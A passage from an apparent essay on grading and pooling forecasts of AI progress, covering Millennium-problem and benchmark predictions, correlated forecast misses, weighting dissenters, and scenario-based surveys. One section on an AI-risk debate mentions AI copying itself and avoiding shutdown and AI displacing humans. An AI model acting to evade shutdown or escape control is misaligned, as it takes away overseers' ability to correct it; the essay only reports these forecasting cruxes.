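| Metaculus users | Question opened October 2024 | An AI operating independently settles one, and a peer-reviewed journal publishes the proof | Median December 2035 |
| LEAP experts | August–September 2025 | AI solves or substantially helps to solve one, and the Clay institute reports the solution | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
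| Todd | Before the solution | AI solves one by December 2027 | 7% |
| Top human and AI forecasters, reported by Alexander | Summer 2026 | AI solves one in 2026 | 5% |

The median of 2054 and the 5% chance for 2026 may have implied similar odds of an early solution, although the median looks far worse. Suppose someone in December 2024 thought AI had the same chance of solving such a problem every year, and an even chance of doing so within thirty years. That person would have given it a 4.5% chance by the end of 2026. A median date can be 28 years too late even if researchers allowed for an early solution, but the median alone doesn't show how many of them did.

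Surveys of AI researchers have other known weaknesses. AI Impacts' *FAQ* acknowledges that answers are sensitive to seemingly unimportant choices of framing, which is why the survey keeps all its framings and asks almost identical questions from year to year. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists the risk that such surveys include too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. If this survey did, the bias should have made its forecast date too early, but the date was still decades too late.

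LEAP's forecasts are the hardest to grade because of the resolution rules. The Clay institute requires a two-year wait after publication, so the 2027 question could resolve "yes" only if someone had published the solution by the end of 2025. It will therefore almost certainly resolve "no", even though AI solved a Millennium problem more than a year before the deadline.

The scoring will then penalize forecasters for being too optimistic. LEAP's median of 10% for 2027 will get a Brier score of 0.01, while Dan Mayland's 2% will get 0.0004 (lower is better). Todd calls the 7% "woefully off", which is true of it as a forecast of the mathematics. But if it was Todd's answer to LEAP's question, which has the same 2027 deadline, it will score slightly better than the panel's median.

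The outcome of the 2030 forecast is still uncertain. The middle half of LEAP's experts gave probabilities from 10% to 50%, and the superforecasters' median was almost the same as the experts'. If a journal publishes the Navier–Stokes proof in 2027, the two-year wait will end in 2029, leaving the Clay Institute little more than a year to recognise it. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that seven years passed between the publication of the Poincaré proof, the only earlier solution, and the Clay Institute's announcement that it had met the conditions for the prize. At that pace, the Clay Institute would recognise the Navier–Stokes proof in 2033 at the earliest.

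The Metaculus question instead requires the AI to be "operating independently". OpenAI's agents were autonomous, but mathematicians directed them, so people could reasonably disagree about whether they met this condition. In any case, the forecasters' range was wide, with a quarter of their probability after August 2045 and 7.3% after 2070.

The 5% forecast is the clearest miss, because it concerns the year in which the solution came. It is also the least documented, since Alexander attributes it to top forecasters in general and not to a particular question. It can't have been based on Clay's two-year rule, because under that rule a problem still open that summer had no chance of counting as solved in 2026.

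Forecasters who gave 5% in the summer of 2026 also lacked important evidence. They could follow the published results of released models, but OpenAI's mathematicians knew what the unreleased one could do. A forecast can be sensible given public information and still look far too low to someone inside the company. Outside forecasters could reduce this error by asking how far unreleased models are usually ahead of released ones, but they can't remove it.

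The public statement from early 2025 that many LEAP forecasters cited turned out to be a very good clue. In it, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said a solution might be a year and a half away, and later press coverage suggested the problem was Navier–Stokes. A solution to that problem arrived about twenty months after the statement, though from a different company. The statement was the biggest influence on Mayland's forecasts of 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040, and Mayland was surprised that other panellists hadn't given it more weight. Mayland also had to decide whether Hassabis was exaggerating, as company leaders sometimes do.

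### A panel that came close on 2025

A survey by AI Digest, which publishes explainers and demonstrations of AI, gives a more favourable picture of forecasters. Its 421 respondents predicted where several measures would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the FrontierMath benchmark, later compared their median forecasts with the results:

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
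|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact, and the one for SWE-Bench was too high. The only large error was on Cybench, where the forecast was 20 points too low. Based on the written explanations, Epoch AI suspects this happened because some respondents argued from how hard the tasks were instead of extending the trend, and others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that might make their models look dangerous.

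The panel's final median forecast for FrontierMath was accurate partly because many members answered after seeing a sudden advance. According to AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025), the survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and OpenAI announced its o3 model in the middle of it. The model scored 24% on FrontierMath, where the record had been 2%. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that this score was already higher than the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement, so the panel had missed an advance that happened within weeks. People who answered later gave much higher forecasts.

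The survey's respondents were also an unusual group. AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and social media, and most of those with experience in AI had five years of it or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents who expected such machines before 2030 tended to give higher benchmark forecasts, but they were about as accurate as the others.

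The panel did worse on measures without a well-established trend. It expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but they reached $30.4 billion. It also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological change as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of the risks from its models. The median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three. Only the last increase was a surprise, and Epoch AI thinks respondents underestimated how much a model could help people without expertise in biology. Because the three forecasts averaged 52%, the fact that all three increases happened is little evidence of poor calibration.

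### FrontierMath in 2026

LEAP's experts already knew about o3 when they made their FrontierMath forecasts in 2025. Murphy and colleagues report that the experts' median forecast for 2030 was 75%, and the public's was 50%. Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the panel, forecast 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. AI scored 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

Well before the end of 2026, results had passed or come close to several forecasts for that date:

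| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% (Todd, above most of the panel) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | 23% (Todd, above most of the panel) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 hours (superforecasters) | 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May 2026 |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion a year (superforecasters) | $100 billion a year by July 2026 |

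An AI's time horizon is the length of software task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, maintains the measure. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026 and showed forecasters a record of 1.5 hours. METR published the new result before the survey closed, so the record rose most of the way to the year-end forecast in under three weeks.

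Even FrontierMath's rise in 2026 may not have been a large break in the trend. The record rose from o3's 24% at the end of 2024 to 40% a year later, then to 94% in about nine months. On the log-odds scale, the first rise was 0.75 and the second was 3.16. At the earlier pace, the second rise would have taken 4.2 years, so the 94% score came about three and a half years early. But if the trend starts from the 2% record of November 2024, the earlier pace was 3.2 a year, and the score came only about three months early. Both figures are below the ten years that AI Impacts requires for even a moderate discontinuity.

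Someone who had fitted a line through the 2% would therefore have expected something close to what happened. Todd admits missing this. In log-odds, a rise from 2% to 4% (0.71) is about the same size as one from 10% to 20% (0.81), but Todd had treated it as closer to one from 10% to 12% (0.20).

Todd's forecasts about the wider economy were more accurate. Like most forecasters, Todd expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now, and there have been none. Todd's median forecast for the leading AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which may prove too high.

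### How much one surprise proves

Alexander calls AI a forecasting anomaly, a field where techniques that work elsewhere seem to fail. Some of the experts Alexander consulted don't agree that there is a problem. Anyone who looks for a surprise afterwards will usually find one, because even unlikely events sometimes happen. Among fourteen independent events that each have a 5% chance, at least one is slightly more likely than not to happen.

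The strength of the evidence depends on how many similar forecasts there were. One explanation of the 5% forecast is that forecasters are calibrated. Another is that they make the odds of sudden AI advances five times too low, so that events they put at 5% really have a 21% chance. Such an event is 4.2 times more likely to happen under the second explanation, so a single one happening is a fairly strong hint that the second explanation is right.

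But each 5% event that does not happen slightly favours the first explanation, under which the chance of it not happening was 95%, compared with 79% under the second. After one success and eight such non-events, the two explanations are about equally well supported. A critic who cites the Navier–Stokes forecast would need to say how many other sudden advances the same forecasters had put at 5%, and how many of those never happened.

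Lists of questions chosen in advance are better evidence, because nobody could have selected the questions for their outcomes. In the tournament, whose questions date from 2022, the headline AI results were all higher than the forecasts. In AI Digest's survey, whose questions date from late 2024, four of the five benchmark results were higher, but two of those were very close, and chance alone would produce at least four out of five about 19% of the time. The tournament is therefore much stronger evidence than the survey that forecasters habitually underestimate AI.

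### Several misses with the same cause

The tournament's three benchmark surprises were closely related. Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The same improvements in language models then raised the scores on mathematics problems, exam questions and long texts. Someone who underestimated those improvements would have made forecasts that were too low on all three.

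How much this matters can be calculated for the averages of 12% and 30% given earlier:

| Group | Chance that a calibrated forecaster does this badly if the three results are independent | The same chance if they rise and fall together completely |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.8% | 12% |
| Domain experts | 12% | 30% |

It is hard to believe that the superforecasters were calibrated if the results are independent, but if the results move together, they amount to a single, fairly ordinary surprise. The results must be partly correlated, and probably more so than most lists of failed forecasts suggest.

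Todd describes how one judgement can make many forecasts wrong. In early 2025, AI seemed to have been improving faster since 2024, but nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. Todd often forecast a result halfway between the older trend and the faster one. That was reasonable for each question on its own, but the faster trend continued, so those forecasts were all too low. If progress had slowed, they would all have been too high.

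Solutions to the Millennium problems clustered in the same way. Mathematicians had solved only one of the seven in a quarter-century. Then OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result came in September 2026, and the Riemann proof, which MoveTheNeedle.news reported, followed in November. By October 2026, AI had also solved hundreds of other open problems. A forecaster who had separately given each problem a tiny chance would have seen many separate unlikely events, when the main surprise was that AI had become good at research mathematics.

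Pooling cannot cancel this error because most forecasters share it. If everyone relies on the slower trend, adding more forecasters makes the pool look more certain without bringing it closer to the truth.

Even people who expect very fast AI progress can all underestimate it. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes the acceleration of AI research as very unexpected, although the group behind it had written *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid progress. METR had estimated that Anthropic was advancing AI at about twice the historical rate, and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given a 50% chance that AI would replace human researchers at a leading company before 2029. In the update, everyone in the group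 thought this would probably happen in 2027.

This change in forecasts can't show that the earlier dates were wrong, because the outcome isn't known yet. But the group moved together because its members were responding to the same estimate. If METR's figure turns out too high, they will all have made the same mistake in the other direction.

### Who chooses the forecasts

Different selections of forecasts give opposite impressions. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks "the loudest public predictions about AI". By September 2026, it had settled five of its eleven predictions and marked four as missed, including claims that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. All four predicted more than happened. The only correct prediction was the olympiad gold, which Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think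 won with 35 points out of 42.

The predictions that get the most attention tend to be the boldest, so a collection of them will include many that were too optimistic. Todd, who looked mainly at panels and surveys, found that nearly everyone except the leaders of AI companies had predicted slower progress than occurred, and that the leaders had predicted only slightly faster progress. By Todd's estimate, advances the leaders expected within six months usually took six to eighteen months. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to foresee AI's progress in mathematics. The AI critic Gary Marcus dismissed his prediction as "pure fantasy".

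Some figures that look like forecasts of AI progress shouldn't be on either list. In LEAP, experts predicted, on average, that 23% of panellists would choose "rapid" to describe progress by 2030. The institute first published this figure as a probability and later corrected it. If almost all the panellists choose "rapid" in 2030, the 23% will be a poor forecast of their votes, but critics won't be able to cite it as a case where an event given a 23% chance happened.

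Tracking how the same people's forecasts change over time avoids some of these problems. Calibrated forecasters will often revise their forecasts, but nobody should be able to predict in which direction. If their forecasts of AI progress rise year after year, they should have raised them earlier.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved thirteen years closer, from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. The organisers had widened the survey from two conferences to six publication venues, so some of the shift may be due to a change in who answered.

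LEAP asked its panel in 2025 and again in the spring of 2026 to forecast AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is comparable to electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Because these averages cover the same people, the increases don't come from a change in who answered. Individual changes varied much more. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 15% of participants raised their forecasts by more than one level and 11% lowered them by that much.

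Superforecasters' 2022 forecasts fell further below the actual AI results than any other group's, but superforecasters no longer expect slower progress than experts on every measure. By May 2026, their median date for AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success was 2028, while the experts' was 2030. An organiser who raised superforecasters' AI forecasts to correct for the 2022 tournament would be adjusting the forecasts of people who had already begun to change their minds.

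## When a dissenting minority should count for more

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to the olympiad gold that AI won in July 2025, and domain experts gave it 8.6%. Pooling the two figures would have produced one of these forecasts:

| Pooling rule | Forecast | Log score once AI had won (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of probabilities | 5.5% | 2.91 |
| Average of log-odds | 4.5% | 3.10 |
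| Average of log-odds, extremized from 50% by 1.5 | 1.0% | 4.59 |

All three score worse than the experts' 8.6%, which gets 2.45. No weighting of the two groups could have given more than 8.6%, because an average can't exceed its highest input. Extremizing can go beyond the inputs, but extremizing by a factor of 1.5 from a starting point of 2% gives only 6.7%.

But the 2.3% and the 8.6% each summarise forecasts from dozens of people, some of whom probably gave gold a much higher chance than their group's figure. To do much better, an organiser would have had to identify those people before anyone knew the result, without also giving more weight to people who were wrong.

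### Weights for past accuracy and for expertise

One way to identify dissenters who deserve more weight is to check who has been right before. *Forecasting skill of a crowd-prediction platform* (2023) describes how Metaculus does this for its own forecast. Extra weight can greatly change a lopsided panel's pooled forecast. If the 60% forecaster on the sample panel counted three times, the average of probabilities would rise from 10.6% to 18.8%, and the average of log-odds from 3.3% to 6.1%.

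Forecasters' track records are least useful for rare events. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, Sempere imagines a catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening each year. It would take 50 years on average to happen, and until then the people who said 2% would have a worse record than those who said roughly zero.

How much this matters depends on how the organiser uses the forecasters' track records. Suppose one person forecasts a 2% chance of catastrophe every year, which is correct, and another forecasts 0.1%. There is a 55% chance that 30 years will pass without a catastrophe, in which case the second person will have the better score. An organiser who keeps only the top-ranked forecaster will then drop the one who was right. If the organiser instead starts with equal weights and updates them by Bayes' rule, the 2% forecaster still has 36% of the weight after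 30 years without a catastrophe, and 92% if one happens the year after.

A good record on short-term questions may also come from habits that make long-term forecasts worse. Sempere's example is the belief that things will change more slowly than you think, which is useful for forecasting the next few months but perhaps not the next ten years. Forecasters with good records also disagree about AI, so an organiser who decides to trust them still has to choose among them. Sempere's own group, Samotsvety, expects more transformative change from AI than the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament did.

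Weighting by expertise would have improved the forecast on the olympiad question, but would have raised the probability to 8.6% at most. The same weighting would have made the tournament's climate-technology forecasts worse, because the experts' forecasts there were bolder and less accurate.

Knowledge of a field may help forecasters more if they also study their own mistakes. Sempere quotes Dan Luu's review of people who made long-range predictions. The relatively accurate ones understood their subject deeply and tended to learn from their errors. People who applied a few big ideas to everything generally did badly, whether or not the ideas were correct.

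Someone can expect great change and still miss the form it takes. Sempere says, for example, that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI, failed to predict the rise of large language models, as did observers in general. Other bold forecasts failed outright, including four of the five well-publicised predictions that AI Forecast Ledger had settled by September 2026.

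Even so, a success rate of one in five is ten times the sample panel's median of 2%. If the organiser lowered the 60% forecast to 20%, the average of probabilities would still be about 6.5%. Dissenters can therefore be wrong most of the time and still deserve more influence than the median gives them, although five predictions that became known for being bold are a poor guide to how often panel members are right.

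### Asking people to predict each other's answers

Most people who don't know the capital of Pennsylvania guess Philadelphia. The minority who know it is Harrisburg also know most people will get it wrong. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) use this difference in expectations to identify the informed minority without records of past accuracy.

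In the "surprisingly popular" method, the organiser asks each person to answer a question and to predict what percentage of other people will give each answer. The organiser then averages the predictions and chooses the answer that got more votes than predicted. When the question is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, that answer is "no".

Prelec and colleagues also prove that votes and stated confidence aren't enough. They construct two questions on which ideal Bayesian respondents vote identically and are equally confident, although the correct answers differ:

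| | Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania? | Is Columbia the capital of South Carolina? |
|---|---|---|
| Share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those voting no | 83% | 83% |
| Yes votes predicted by those voting yes | 86% | 50% |
| Yes votes predicted by those voting no | 71% | 25% |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

Any method that uses only the first three rows must give the same answer to both questions, so it must get one of them wrong. The averages, the median and extremizing all have this limitation because they use only people's probabilities. The predictions in the next two rows distinguish the questions, since everyone expects more than 67% to vote yes for Philadelphia and fewer than 67% to do so for Columbia.

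Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote. It made 48% fewer on the state capitals but only 14% fewer on general knowledge, where people mostly predicted that answers would split almost evenly.

The art questions most resemble questions about a capability jump. Everyone knows that expensive works are rare, so anyone unsure about a painting guesses low. An average professional had a 30% chance of valuing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but a majority did so only 10% of the time. This happened because the vote counted the same base rate once for each voter. The surprisingly popular method corrected for this by requiring only about 25% of the votes, instead of half, for a high valuation.

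All of these questions had answers that somebody could already know. Prelec and colleagues warn that if the available evidence is incomplete or misleading, the answer that fits it best may be wrong. They suggest asking whether something is more likely than not "given current evidence". They also warn that on controversial subjects people may lie about what they expect others to say, to make their own answer look surprisingly popular.

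Research on future events has been more limited. *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (Rutchick, Ross and colleagues, 2020) reports three preregistered studies, on football games, basketball games and the 2018 US midterm elections. Forecasters can draw on many earlier games and elections, but not on many earlier jumps in AI capability.

The method also selects an answer instead of giving a probability. Only one member of the sample panel thinks a jump is more likely than not, so the result would depend heavily on a single vote. The surprisingly popular answer would be "yes" if the panel had expected fewer than 10% to hold that view, and "no" if it had expected more.

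Martinie, Wilkening and Howe (2020), in *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd*, adapted the idea to probabilities. Each person gives a forecast p and a guess m of the average forecast of the others. Person i's weight is:

wᵢ = |pᵢ − mᵢ| / (|p₁ − m₁| + … + |pₙ − mₙ|)

The organiser then takes a weighted average of the forecasts, giving little weight to people who expect everyone to agree with them, since they presumably know only what everyone knows. In the underlying model, a larger gap between someone's own forecast and the forecast they expect from others means that their private evidence has moved them further from a shared starting point.

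Martinie and colleagues tested this on 500 true-or-false statements from school science, using answers from 459 people. When extremized by a factor of 2.5, chosen in advance, the method scored 6.6 points higher than a simple average on a 100-point version of the Brier score, and 6.2 points higher than a simple average extremized by the same factor.

The formula can drastically change the pooled forecast of a lopsided panel. If every member of the sample panel guesses that the others average 3%, the two tail views get 87% of the weight and the pooled forecast is 44%. If the 60% forecaster instead believes that everyone else says 60%, that forecaster's weight falls to zero and the pooled forecast drops to 21%.

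That is sensible if people who knowingly disagree have better evidence, but a crank can also know that nobody agrees. In the lottery example from the debate about averaging probabilities, nine people say 1 in 100 million and one says 1 in 10. If all ten correctly guess the average of the others, the gap is about 1.1 percentage points for each of the nine and 10 for the tenth. The tenth therefore gets half the weight, and the pooled chance of winning is about 5%, five times the simple average.

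Dissenters don't always know how isolated they are. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the strongest believers in AI risk in the 2022 tournament overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of that risk. Martinie's formula would have given them less weight for that mistake, even if their arguments were good.

### Eight weeks of argument

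If a minority has better evidence, explaining it should change some minds. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested this with 22 people who strongly disagreed about whether AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100. The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The concerned group had eleven experts, recruited through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and through the wider effective altruism community.

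For eight weeks the participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and revised their forecasts. They also searched for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's mind. For example, a sceptic whose forecast is 1% might raise it to 3.4% if some event happens by 2030 and lower it to 0.4% if it doesn't. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

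| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median sceptic | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Median concerned participant | 25% | 20% |
| The two medians pooled by averaging probabilities | 12.6% | 10.1% |
| The two medians pooled by averaging log-odds | 1.8% | 1.7% |

The debate explained little of even this small change in forecasts. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them attributed this to the attention AI risk had begun to get from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why the two groups still disagreed.

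One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

The sceptics and the concerned group gave similar odds that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100, with medians of 90% and 88% respectively. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned group started from the record of more intelligent species driving others to extinction, and trusted theoretical arguments with several steps more than the sceptics did.

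Although the debate didn't produce agreement, this result can help an organiser choose a pooling rule. If people disagree because they have seen different evidence, sharing it for many hours should bring them closer together. If it doesn't, they are probably relying on different models of the world. That strengthens the mixture argument for averaging probabilities and weakens the case for extremizing.

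The debate was an extreme case, because the organisers had recruited the participants for their disagreement and the outcome may not be known for decades. A debate about next year's benchmark scores could go differently. Both groups said that real demonstrations would affect their views, and a test result can still persuade a sceptic who doubts a theoretical argument.

### Splitting the question by scenario

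When people rely on different models, an organiser can ask about the models directly. Suppose a capability jump has a 60% chance if AI progress is fast and a 1% chance if it is slow, and fast progress has a 10% chance. The overall forecast is:

0.10 × 60% + 0.90 × 1% = 6.9%

Six of the forecast's 6.9 percentage points come from the fast scenario. Doubling that scenario's weight to 20% would raise the forecast to 12.8%, while halving the chance of a jump under slow progress would lower it only to 6.45%. A panel with limited time should therefore discuss how likely fast progress is and what would follow from it.

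Pooling the parts separately can give the wrong total. Say two forecasters agree that slow progress would bring no jump but disagree about the rest:

| | Chance of fast progress | Chance of a jump if progress is fast | Overall chance of a jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 2% | 20% | 0.4% |
| Forecaster B | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| Average | 26% | 50% | 20.2% |

Multiplying the averages in the first two columns gives 13%, well below the 20.2% average of the overall forecasts. The product is lower because the forecaster who thinks fast progress is likely also expects more from it. The organiser should combine each person's answers before averaging across people.

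Large surveys now ask for forecasts under specific scenarios. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) described three levels of AI progress by 2030 and asked economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public to forecast the US economy under each. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all jobs that take five days, and in the rapid scenario, it surpasses every freelance software engineer.

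| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists' average probability | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| Economists' median forecast of annual GDP growth, 2025–2029 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% |

Weighting the growth forecasts by the probabilities gives 2.5%, the same as the economists' median forecast when they weren't told which scenario to assume. The organisers also checked each person's answers for consistency and invited people to revise inconsistent ones.

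Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, LEAP used similar scenarios to ask experts about AI-related catastrophes that would kill over a tenth of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. If rapid progress has the 14% chance the economists gave it, and every other scenario is only as dangerous as slow progress, the overall risk is 3.1%, with nearly half of that coming from the rapid scenario.

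Scenarios have problems of their own. Two people may both expect "rapid" progress while one imagines AI just over the threshold and the other imagines AI far beyond it. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that their scenarios combine software and robots, although AI could advance quickly in one and slowly in the other. Also, only one of the three scenarios can happen, so nobody will ever be able to score the forecasts for the other two.

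### Reporting the spread

Toby Ord advises using the whole spread of forecasts to make a decision instead of first reducing it to one probability. A single probability is enough for a simple bet, but it can hide the value of waiting to learn more.

If a capability jump would cause a loss of 100 and a precaution costing 5 would prevent it, then at the sample panel's average of 10.6%, the precaution is worth about 5.6 more than it costs. Another option is a test, costing 1, that shows in time whether the eight low forecasters or the two high ones have the better model.

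If the low forecasters are right, the chance of a jump is 1.9% and you can skip the precaution. If the high forecasters are right, the chance is 45% and the precaution is worth 40 more than it costs. If each forecaster is equally likely to be right, the test produces an average gain of 8, or 7 after paying for the test, which is better than buying the precaution immediately. But if all ten forecasters had said 10.6%, the test would be worthless because there would be no camps to choose between.

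Jaime Sevilla recommends publishing the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the forecasts and the number of forecasters. For the sample panel, these percentiles are roughly 1%, 2% and 33%. On a panel of ten, the 90th percentile depends heavily on one or two people, so their reasons are worth publishing too.

For forecasts of quantities, an organiser can also measure how much of the spread comes from disagreement. The pooled variance is the average variance of the individual forecasts plus the variance of their means, and the second term measures the disagreement.

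Karger and colleagues applied this to the economists in their survey. They fitted a probability distribution to each person's 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, and divided the variance again by whether it arose within scenarios or between them:

| Source of variance | GDP growth, 2030 | Labour force participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty within a scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
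| Disagreement between economists within a scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about the scenario | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about the scenario | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Most of the variance comes from each economist's own uncertainty. Where the economists disagreed, it was mainly about how a given level of AI would affect the economy. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued instead that such disagreements are mostly about how fast AI will improve. These conclusions could differ partly because economists imagine different things when they read the same scenario.

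Splitting a question about a capability jump by scenario can still be useful, even though the choice of scenario accounts for only about 5% of the variance in the GDP growth forecasts. The economists' growth forecasts ranged from 2.0% to 3.3% across the three scenarios, a narrower range than the median economist's own 10th to 90th percentile range of 1.0% to 4.0%. In the earlier example, the chance of a jump goes from 1% to 60% depending on the scenario, which accounts for 49% of the variance.

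The same calculation works for a yes-or-no question if we count the event as 1 and its absence as 0. On the sample panel, disagreement accounts for 36% of the variance. If all ten members said 10.6%, disagreement would account for none. Publishing this share next to the average would let readers tell the two panels apart.

How an organiser combines ranges also affects how much disagreement readers see. For growth in 2045–2049 under rapid AI progress, the median of the economists' 90th percentiles was 7.0%. When Karger and colleagues pooled the full distributions, the 90th percentile was 8.4%. They treat the medians as their main results and use the pooled distributions to show disagreement.

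### Sevilla's flowchart on a capability jump

Sevilla has turned his advice on pooling into a flowchart, with averaging log-odds as the default and exceptions for particular kinds of panel. On the sample panel, the answers to its questions matter a great deal:

| Situation | Recommended method | Sample panel's result |
|---|---|---|
| None of the exceptions below applies | Average the log-odds | 3.3% |
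| The forecasts come from models with mutually exclusive assumptions | Average the probabilities | 10.6% |
| Some outliers are badly calibrated | Drop them and average the log-odds | 1.5% without the two tail views, 4.1% without the lowest forecast |
| There are badly calibrated outliers, but the organiser can't remove them | Take the median | 2% |
| The forecasters tend to overestimate how often events happen | Correct the pool downwards, for instance with the geometric mean of probabilities | 3.0% |
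| Their pooled forecasts have been underconfident | Extremize | 0.6% with a factor of 1.5 from 50% |

An organiser can probably rule out the last two exceptions for AI, because both adjustments lower the forecast and the AI forecasts in the 2022 tournament were already too low. Sevilla has also stopped recommending the geometric mean of probabilities, because it no longer beat the average of log-odds when he repeated the test on Metaculus data.

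The advice about outliers is harder to follow, because nobody can yet check which forecasters are badly calibrated about capability jumps, and dropping the highest forecasts moves the result in the opposite direction from dropping the lowest. Using the median avoids having to choose which forecasts to drop, but it also discards most of the information in the extreme ones.

The choice between 10.6% and 3.3% then depends on whether the forecasters are using models that can't both be right. Their written reasons are the best evidence of whether they are.

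A reader asked Sevilla about a similar case, in which fitting different distributions to the same data produced estimates of extinction risk that differed by many orders of magnitude. The reader preferred the median, but Sevilla preferred the mean. He argued that when estimates differ this much, the uncertainty is mostly about whether the high estimate is right, so the priority should be to rule that possibility out. He would still have reported both the mean and the median, to show how easily the answer could change.
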